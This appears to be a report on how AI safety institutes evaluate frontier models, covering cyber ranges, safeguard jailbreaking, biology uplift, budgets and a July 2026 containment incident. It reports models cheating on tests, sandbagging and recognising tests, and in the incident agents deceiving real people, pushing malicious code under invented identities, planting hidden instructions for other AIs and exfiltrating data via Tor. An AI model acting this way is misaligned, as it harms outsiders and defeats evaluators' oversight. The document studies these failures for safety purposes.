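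Evaluators who compare models have to put similar effort into each. If an institute spends months tuning its setup for one developer's models and only an afternoon on a rival's, part of the measured gap will come from the difference in tuning. AISI did no special tuning for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and warned that it had probably underestimated them slightly.

Models respond differently each time, so evaluators repeat every task. For the trends report, AISI normally ran 10 attempts per task. Each attempt produces a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. A range attempt produces far more text than anyone can read, so evaluators use software to find the passages a person should review. AISI has released two open-source tools for this, Inspect Scout and Transect.

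The main thing to look for in a transcript is why the model failed. It may have refused, lost its connection to a tool, run out of budget or lacked the skill, and only a lack of skill shows a limit on its capability. Transcripts don't always make the reason clear. When open-weight models stalled partway through a cyber range, AISI could not tell whether they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

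The evaluators then estimate how far chance could have moved the result, since a model's score varies from run to run and would differ on another set of tasks. AISI accounted for both kinds of variation when it estimated time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, within a deliberately small budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI resampled its tasks and runs 1,000 times and reported the spread. It also recalculated how quickly time horizons double, leaving out one model at a time. Its February estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and the recalculated estimates ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the trend before April 2026 did not depend on any single model. But this method fails when a model succeeds at nearly everything.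 Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could not find the upper limit of its time horizon.

Published scores can also change for reasons that error bars don't cover. After AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Digital Today reported scores on the hardest tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos, which AISI had first put at 73%. AISI may have changed the tasks or added runs. The 4.4-point drop in Mythos's score is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two models.

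### Reporting, retesting and publishing

The developer should see the findings first, while it can still fix the product. It can also point out errors in the setup, such as a tool the model could not use. The institute should invite factual corrections but decide the conclusions itself.

Ministers and security agencies need a different briefing on what has changed and what they could do about it. In Britain, AISI passes its cyber findings to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which writes advice for businesses. According to Constantin, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

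If the developer changes its safeguards, the institute should repeat the tests that the old safeguards failed and add new ones, because repeating only the old attacks may show just that the developer has blocked those particular attacks. The final report should identify the version tested so readers can tell whether it matches the product on sale.

An institute cannot publish everything. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, partly because they could help an attacker. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, 18 days after testing ended and two weeks after OpenAI released the system card.

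An institute can also pool its results. The trends report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025.

| Measure in the trends report | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in late 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
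| Biology questions, compared with PhD holders | 40% below in 2022 | Up to 60% above in 2025 |
| Success on tests of skills needed for self-replication | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |

AISI also used outside data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months, and found that over a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social contact. The report doesn't compare named developers, by AISI's choice, so it is less useful for choosing a model than for judging how soon a policy will go out of date. The report itself dated quickly. It put the doubling time for cyber tasks at about eight months, but by February 2026 AISI had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and in April two new models exceeded even that faster trend.

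### A cyber evaluation in full

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has about 20 machines spread over four subnets (separate sections of the network). The model starts with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database by exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The steps mostly have to happen in order. AISI gave the model a simple scaffold, a standard set of security tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that a full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

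AISI had deliberately built weaknesses into this network, and no one was defending it. Zero Energy is harder because it has automated security controls and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), "no deliberately planted route to compromise". It represents the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

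| Range | Model | AISI's results published | Attempts that solved the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
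| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The Kimi K3 figure comes from TechInformed's account of AISI's joint test with CAISI. Sources differ on GPT-5.5. Digital Today gave 2 of 10, from AISI's first report, while AISI gave 3 of 10 in May. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

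Ten attempts are too few to detect small differences. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 in more than a third of such comparisons. There is better evidence of improvement from Cooling Tower, the industrial range, which the newer version solved three times and the earlier version never solved. Counting the steps completed also helps, because it distinguishes attempts that failed near the end from those that failed early.

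On Zero Energy, the median successful attempt by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 pointed out that coverage contrasting those five hours with the five months AISI spent on the range was comparing passing a test with building one. No published figure shows how long human attackers would need.

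AISI was most struck that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. This is stronger evidence of skill than completing The Last Ones, because the designers had not left a route through this network for the models to find.

The test had several limits, which Thesis9 drew from AISI's account:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.
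- Nobody was watching the network and responding, so a model that made a lot of noise paid no price for it.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began much like an attacker who already has a foothold.

The setup error matters most for the question the test was meant to answer. AISI has good evidence that these models can spread through a hardened network once inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in. It plans to test getting in and spreading separately in the next version. It also wants to test other developers' models, since all three so far came from OpenAI.

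GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because, as AISI noted, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Without a planted route, evaluators also cannot be sure that the range is solvable until something solves it. The Astra results showed that it is, but they also made the range much less useful. If every new model scores 100%, AISI can compare them only by time and cost.

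### A safeguard evaluation

In the spring of 2026, AISI's experts tested the protections on GPT-5.5 by looking for a universal jailbreak. According to The Decoder, they developed one in six hours, and it worked on every cyber request that OpenAI had flagged as malicious, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. The only public measurement is therefore of the original weakness. An institute can reduce this risk by asking for the final version several days before launch and running a short trial to confirm that the filters are on.

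Counting hours is more informative than a pass or a fail, since AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. The trends report compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the better protected one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. But the hours also depend on the testers. A team that has already broken three models from the same developer will probably work faster on the fourth, so the final report should describe the team's experience and what the developer told it about the filters. Safeguards that take experts six hours to break also won't stop amateurs for long once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because others can copy it in minutes.

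### A biology and chemistry evaluation

AISI's biology and chemistry tests start with what models know and move towards how much practical help they can give. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024.

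AISI also asks models to write full experimental protocols, because knowing facts is different from being able to plan an experiment. Grading models score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI then had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory to check that the scores were accurate. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024.

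An uplift study measures how much a model helps a person do a task. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote a protocol for a virology procedure, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), the success rate with a model would be about 34%, not 47%.

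Someone with a feasible protocol still has to do the laboratory work. AISI found models up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix problems in the laboratory, so this barrier is getting lower. It is uncertain how much lower, because someone with a good plan and good advice may still lack materials or manual skill.

### Cheating

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber tests. It defined cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. All five models tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More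 capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI suspects that the rate depends largely on how each developer trains its models.

These figures are for attempted cheating. At CAISI, Hamin and Edelman counted the runs in which cheating produced a successful score. On two public test sets, they found each type of cheating in 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs. On an internal test of known software flaws, the figure was 4.8%, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. All of these figures are minimums. The two institutes counted different things, so the figures don't show that there is less cheating on CAISI's tests than on AISI's.

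Hamin and Edelman recommend stating the rules clearly, closing loopholes in the tasks and searching the transcripts. AISI uses a language model to monitor for suspicious behaviour at scale. For its published capability results, staff also review transcripts by hand. AISI believes that no successful cheating remains in those results, but acknowledges that the monitor can miss cases.

Simpler checks for cheating, such as asking the model or reading its reasoning, work poorly. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI did not have access to the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

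Cutting off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, prevents models from looking up answers, but it also makes the test less realistic because real attackers have the internet. AISI therefore left access on in a July exercise, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Careful review also takes time, but METR, a non-profit evaluator, found its test of GPT-5.6 Sol badly affected by cheating, and AISI warns that in the worst case cheating can invalidate an entire evaluation.

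### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may underperform on purpose in a capability evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also behave better in a test of its conduct than it would with a customer. By late 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

Models can find out where they are running. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Although AISI had tried to hide identifying details, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

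Evaluators can remove names and dates from the files and fill the environment with realistic data. They can also read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Another check is to run the same task with and without obvious clues. If the model behaves better when the clues are present, its good scores deserve less trust. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because both versions may contain clues that the evaluators overlooked. For example, a company network with no real users, like Zero Energy, might be enough for a capable model to identify the task as a likely test.

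### Leaked tasks and short deadlines

If a test's answers are in a model's training data, the model may remember them instead of working them out. This is harder to catch than looking up answers during the test, because the transcript shows only a quick, correct solution. Public tests are the most vulnerable to this problem. Hamin and Edelman found models using the internet to look up walkthroughs for Cybench, a public set of cyber challenges. A developer could easily collect the same pages as training data.

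AISI's main protection against models having already seen its tasks is to write them itself and keep them private, but outsiders then cannot check whether the tasks are any good. Each test of a closed model also risks exposing the tasks, because the model runs on its developer's servers, where the company could record them. The access agreement should forbid the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them. Evaluators can also check for a leak by writing fresh tasks of similar difficulty and seeing whether the score drops. They need human baselines for both sets, or they may mistake a drop caused by harder questions for evidence of a leak.

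A short access window affects every other safeguard. GPT-6 Astra's median solution on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so four days would allow only two such attempts in a row. Evaluators would have to start all the attempts at once, with little chance to fix a setup mistake and start again. They could also easily drop the careful reading of transcripts as a launch date approaches, because they would already have the headline score. AISI warned in July that faster release cycles could make proper verification difficult.

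Preparation helps most. An institute can have its tasks, scaffold and monitoring software ready and rehearse the whole procedure on a public model. It should decide beforehand which tests to drop first. It can also label a quick result as provisional, as in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and continue testing after launch. But an institute cannot prepare for a new kind of behaviour, and a problem found after launch has already reached users.

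### What a clean result shows

If evaluators run a model 100 times and it never sabotages its task, the true rate of sabotage could still be as high as about 3%. In general, if a behaviour appears in 0 of *n* independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance of *n* clean runs, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the behaviour has probability *p* in each run. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

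The shortcut slightly overstates the limit when *n* is small. If an outcome never occurs in ten runs, the shortcut gives a limit of 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 10 of its attempts at The Last Ones, so its true success rate could have been as high as 26%, not far below the 30% that Mythos achieved. The same reasoning applies to a perfect score. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, but its true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 22%.

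Rare behaviours require many more runs. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to lower the limit to 0.1%, and at that rate a model handling a million similar tasks a day could still misbehave 1,000 times daily. An imperfect monitor raises the limit. If it catches only half of cases, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, so after 100 apparently clean runs the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. A hundred attempts at one task with one set of instructions provide little evidence about other tasks, and if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, more runs of the same kind will not reveal this. An institute should therefore publish any clean result with the number of runs, the conditions and the upper limit on the rate of the behaviour tested for. A minister can learn much more from "no sabotage in 100 runs, which is compatible with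 a rate of up to 3% under these conditions" than from "no sabotage found".

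## Keeping the tests contained and confidential

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities creates some risk. An institute's staff run capable models with the protections switched off, handle unreleased models, and record which attacks work. In July 2026, one of AISI's cyber tests reached people who were not involved in it.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare a new range with an older one. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went outside their task in 10 of the 122 runs and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

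| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the task | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent left public notes that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The rate of 9 in 43 is therefore only a rough guide to how often Mythos 5 would act this way. The other five models had about nine runs each, too few to rule out similar behavior.

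On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run, isolated the machines and shut off internal access to its most capable models.

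AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were alert. Alertness is a weak safeguard against a more persuasive model.

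### Why the agents could reach outsiders

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did in cyber tests, so that agents could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

AISI had done other security work. In March it published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, and in early July it described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Neither effort would have caught an opening that AISI had made on purpose.

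The instructions also contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted scope. The instructions also did not specifically tell agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake explains only part of what happened.

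Some observers thought the models obviously should not have had open internet access, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Others doubted that the models had gone "rogue" at all, since the testers had asked them to hack. This second objection has some force, but later experiments weaken it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation at AISI. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

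An institute can also connect a test to the internet by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. One case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found no further cases as serious in a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts. AISI noticed its own problem in about three days, partly because Tor traffic looks suspicious. An agent using an ordinary connection might have carried on for longer.

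### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before restarting them. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluations that week.

The first change was that staff now have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. An institute can recover some of the lost realism by preloading the tools an agent is likely to need.

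AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope while the test runs. Such a monitor should judge what an agent does, like contacting an unknown address, and give little weight to the agent's explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like those Mythos 5 gave could make monitoring harder, because a bad action may come with a harmless-sounding reason.

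Third, AISI changed how it designs tests. It now limits in advance what an agent could do if it went beyond its task, and checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Solvability is hard to check this way for a range without a planted route, such as Zero Energy, whose November test also had a setup error. Design checks reduce such mistakes but don't remove them, so the isolation has to work even when the task is faulty. AISI (2026) likewise concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

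The work was unfinished when AISI resumed "most" evaluation activity, and AISI itself called it a first phase. In August AISI had said it intended to have METR, the non-profit evaluator, carry out an independent review, but none had appeared on AISI's blog by mid-November. The detailed follow-up studies in October came from AISI and from Anthropic, whose model took most of the actions. The studies are informative, but neither organisation is a disinterested judge of its own part in the incident.

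### What the pause cost

Britain went without its highest-risk cyber tests for about nine weeks, from 28 July to around 1 October. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown by more than a third in those nine weeks. This is only an illustration of how far an institute's knowledge can fall behind during a short stoppage.

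Other restrictions besides the pause also prevented testing. *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), a News International article relaying a Reuters report, says Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for about a month and resumed them around 1 September with new safeguards. By late September, AISI also lacked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI because of the White House's request, as Kelly reported. For part of the nine weeks, AISI therefore could not have run some of these tests even without the pause. These restrictions did not affect open-weight models, so the pause alone delayed any high-risk tests of them that AISI put off.

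Other work continued during the pause, including the simulated supply-chain tests of GPT-6 Astra that AISI published in September. The decision to stop only the riskiest tests seems right, since agents had been acting against strangers for three days before anyone noticed. A second, fully sealed test environment would have made the pause less disruptive, because an institute that keeps one ready can move urgent work there while it repairs the first.

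### Protecting developers' secrets

An institute rarely holds a closed model's weights. It more often holds an access key, a code that lets its computers use the model on the developer's servers. Anyone who steals the key to an unreleased model with its filters off can use that model until someone notices.

In March 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR and used a substantial amount of its credit, though the key worked only for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. It sorts information into four levels of sensitivity, restricts access, and isolates and monitors its networks. It also has a SOC 2 Type I report, in which an outside auditor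 examines whether suitable controls were in place on a given date. A Type II report, which tests whether the controls worked over several months, would be stronger evidence.

The models under test can leak secrets too. The agent that identified AISI from inside its sandbox in April could also have found files about another company's unreleased model if it had been able to reach them, and an agent with internet access could have sent them elsewhere. An institute should therefore keep each developer's material in a separate environment and delete it when the agreed period ends.

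Confidentiality also limits what an institute can publish, and METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows two ways to set those limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. Under the narrower terms for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. The narrower terms suit a state institute better because they protect trade secrets just as well and let readers tell how much of the evidence they are not seeing.

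### Clearing staff

A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified material, granted after a background check. Evaluators need one to do the classified testing that CAISI's agreements allow. Institutes that receive intelligence about hostile states or prepare tests involving weapons have a similar need for cleared staff.

Requiring security clearances for all staff would be wasteful. The checks can take months and often exclude foreign nationals, who make up a large part of the field. Someone who builds software for testing public models may never need to see classified material. An institute can keep classified work in a separate team and give other staff access only to the projects they work on. Nationality can matter even when no classified material is involved, as it did under the American export directive of June 2026.

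Security clearance mainly protects against spies and careless talk. It would not have prevented the July incident, in which no staff member leaked anything.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker first and publish after the flaw is fixed or an agreed deadline passes. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published a study of how far this practice could work for the protections on AI models. It transfers imperfectly because a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so the institute may have to warn all of them. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

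An institute should decide what to withhold based on what a reader could do with it. A working jailbreak or a laboratory protocol could help an attacker directly, so it should go only to the developer and the agencies that can act on it. A score such as "3 of 10 attempts" reveals little, although a hostile state might learn from it which model is worth stealing. After the July incident, AISI published a general account, a technical report and some of the prompts. Schneier on Security noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the prompts from their own incidents.

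The American government has reportedly taken a much broader approach. According to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models for national security reasons. A rule like this is simple and prevents accidental disclosures, but it also suppresses harmless results and leaves outsiders little by which to judge the institute's work.

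### What to ask before an institute receives a model

A new institute can start with question sets, which need few of these precautions because a model without tools cannot contact anyone. Tests with agents need many more. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 12 November 2026, covers several of the checks below, and others follow from the incidents of 2026.

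- Has the institute written down how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and network connection in this particular test?
- Before each test, does someone try to reach the internet from inside the environment? If the test needs a connection, who approved it, and which addresses can the agent reach?
- Would the containment hold if the model ignored its instructions? The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.
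- Has someone confirmed that the task is solvable within the rules? If that is impossible, what extra isolation is in place?
- Who or what watches the runs live, and can it block an action without waiting for a person?
- When did staff last rehearse an emergency shutdown, and how long did it take? AISI needed up to an hour in July, long enough for an agent to do a good deal more.
- How soon do access keys expire, and how quickly can the institute cancel a stolen one?
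- Which people can see each developer's information, and has an outside auditor tested the controls over several months?
- Does the institute keep complete transcripts, with a record of which runs had internet access, so that it can search old tests when a new problem comes to light?
- Who must hear about an incident, and by when? The list should include the people affected as well as the developer.
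- Who decides that a finding is too dangerous to publish, and when does someone review that decision?

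## Staff, pay, money and computing power

Institutes spend most of their money on people. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has a budget model for the American institute in which staff and overheads make up about 85% of spending, and the rest goes on computing and outside contracts. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee in the US government at about $350,000 a year, or nearly $7,000 a week. By comparison, AISI's 12 attempts at Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in model use, if each cost the median of $168.

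### The mix of skills

The Civil Service Commission, which regulates hiring in the British civil service, publishes some evidence of whom AISI recruits. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 senior AISI appointments reported between April and October 2025. Four went to software engineers or people who lead them, and three went to research engineers, who build and run experiments. The other appointees include heads of testing and alignment, a data scientist and a chief information security officer. The list leaves out junior staff and anyone whose name is confidential, so it may undercount specialists in weapons or hacking.

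The table gives an illustrative staff mix for a new 30-person institute that mainly tests cyber skills and has a smaller biology programme.

| Skill | Main work | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Designing tasks, drawing out a model's best performance, reading transcripts | 7 |
| Software engineering | Scaffolds, sandboxes, live monitoring | 7 |
| Security | Building attack tests; protecting the institute's own systems | 5 |
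| Biology and chemistry | Writing and grading tasks, overseeing laboratory studies | 2 |
| Statistics | Deciding how many runs a question needs and what the results support | 1 |
| Policy | Negotiating access, briefing ministers, working with other agencies | 4 |
| Management and operations | Recruitment, legal work, finance | 4 |

At IFP's rates this team would cost roughly $13m a year in the United States, and less where public pay is lower.

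The July incident showed that an institute needs people who can judge whether a model's attack was skilful and people who can run a secure network. Someone who can do the first may have no experience of the second. Biologists and chemists are easier to borrow, and IFP expects CAISI to develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with other departments that already employ the experts.

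IFP also assumes that an institute can hire most of its engineers early, because a finished set of tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". That looks wrong for cyber tests. AISI spent five months building one, Zero Energy, and two models had solved it by the time the first results came out. An institute that moved its engineers to other work after the first round of tests would soon have no tests hard enough to measure new models.

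Planners also tend to underestimate how many non-technical staff an institute needs. IFP allows one support employee for every 6 to 10 technical ones and says this is in line with AISI, but AISI has about as many non-technical staff as technical staff. Part of the difference arises because IFP counts policy teams separately. Even so, an institute that has to negotiate with developers and advise ministers will need far more than a small support team.

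### Britain's budget and headcount

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66m per financial year. The description that gives this figure still names Adam Beaumont as interim director, so it predates the leadership of autumn 2026. A figure of £240m for the whole spending period also circulates. Over four years that would average £60m a year, which suggests that both figures refer to roughly the same budget, but the annual figure is safer to quote because AISI publishes it.

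HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for AISI on 24 October. The money would increase AISI's annual budget by £30m, or almost half, if spread over four years, and would nearly double it if spread over two.

AISI has priority access to £1.5bn of public computing, but that figure is the value of national supercomputing programmes it shares with other users, so it should not be counted as part of AISI's own funding. Some of AISI's own money funds outside researchers rather than testing. Its Alignment Project has awarded over £27m to more than 60 teams, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026.

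Published staff totals for AISI range from 14 to about 200 because they count different people at different times. A written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* gave a figure of 14 researchers in 2023, when the institute was still the Frontier AI Taskforce. In January 2026, an AI Security Institute web page still gave the long-outdated figure of "over 30 technical staff". The annual accounts of the institute's parent department, DSIT (2026), report over 100 technical staff.

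| Total | Period | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2023 | Researchers in the predecessor taskforce |
| Over 30 | Out of date by January 2026 | Technical staff |
| Over 100 | Year to March 2026 | Technical staff |
| About 200 | June 2026 | All staff, including policy, operations and national security |

Dividing £66m by 200 staff gives £330,000 per person. This figure is useful for planning a budget but is a poor guide to pay, because the budget also covers things like computing, contracts and buildings.

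### The American budget

The American totals differ because one includes part of a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10m for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP gets about $15m by adding half of a $10m loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended on 30 September, so $10m is probably the better figure for late 2026. ABC News also gave that figure in November.

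Comparisons with Britain vary because of the same loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, whereas ABC News put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. At $1.33 to the pound, £66m is about $88m, which is 5.9 times $15m and 8.8 times $10m.

The size of the American staff is less certain. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many people as CAISI. CAISI therefore had at most about 65 people if the comparison covers all staff, or at most about 35 technical staff if it covers only them. The budget is consistent with a similar range, since $15m would pay for about 43 people at IFP's rate, with nothing left for computing.

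Transformer also noted that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. That fits the difference in resources, but it isn't a fair measure of CAISI's work, because CAISI does classified testing, whose findings would not normally appear in a system card.

### Proposals to raise American funding

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give the institute a basis in law and authorise $20m a year for it, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The House science committee advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

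Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100m. According to FedScoop, he proposed that amount in an amendment and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources said he withdrew it because House rules stopped the committee from going above a $20m ceiling set by the appropriations committee. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would also authorise $100m, but they had not introduced it by July.

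IFP estimated in more detail that a "limited" institute, able to run basic tests on new American and foreign models, would cost $26m a year. One that could do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84m. President Trump requested $27m for the 2027 fiscal year, close to the estimate for the limited institute. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

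| Annual sum | What it is | Staff it would fund at $350,000 each, with nothing left over |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Appropriation for 2026 | 29 |
| $15m | Appropriation plus half the loan | 43 |
| $20m | H.R. 9363 | 57 |
| $27m | President's request for 2027 | 77 |
| $84m | IFP's estimate for the full task list | 240 |
| $100m | Obernolte's estimate | 286 |

The $20m bill would therefore give CAISI some stability but leave it much smaller than AISI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do what it already does "a little bit better, and a little bit more". A sudden increase to $100m would require CAISI to recruit perhaps 200 people in a field where it already struggles to compete for staff.

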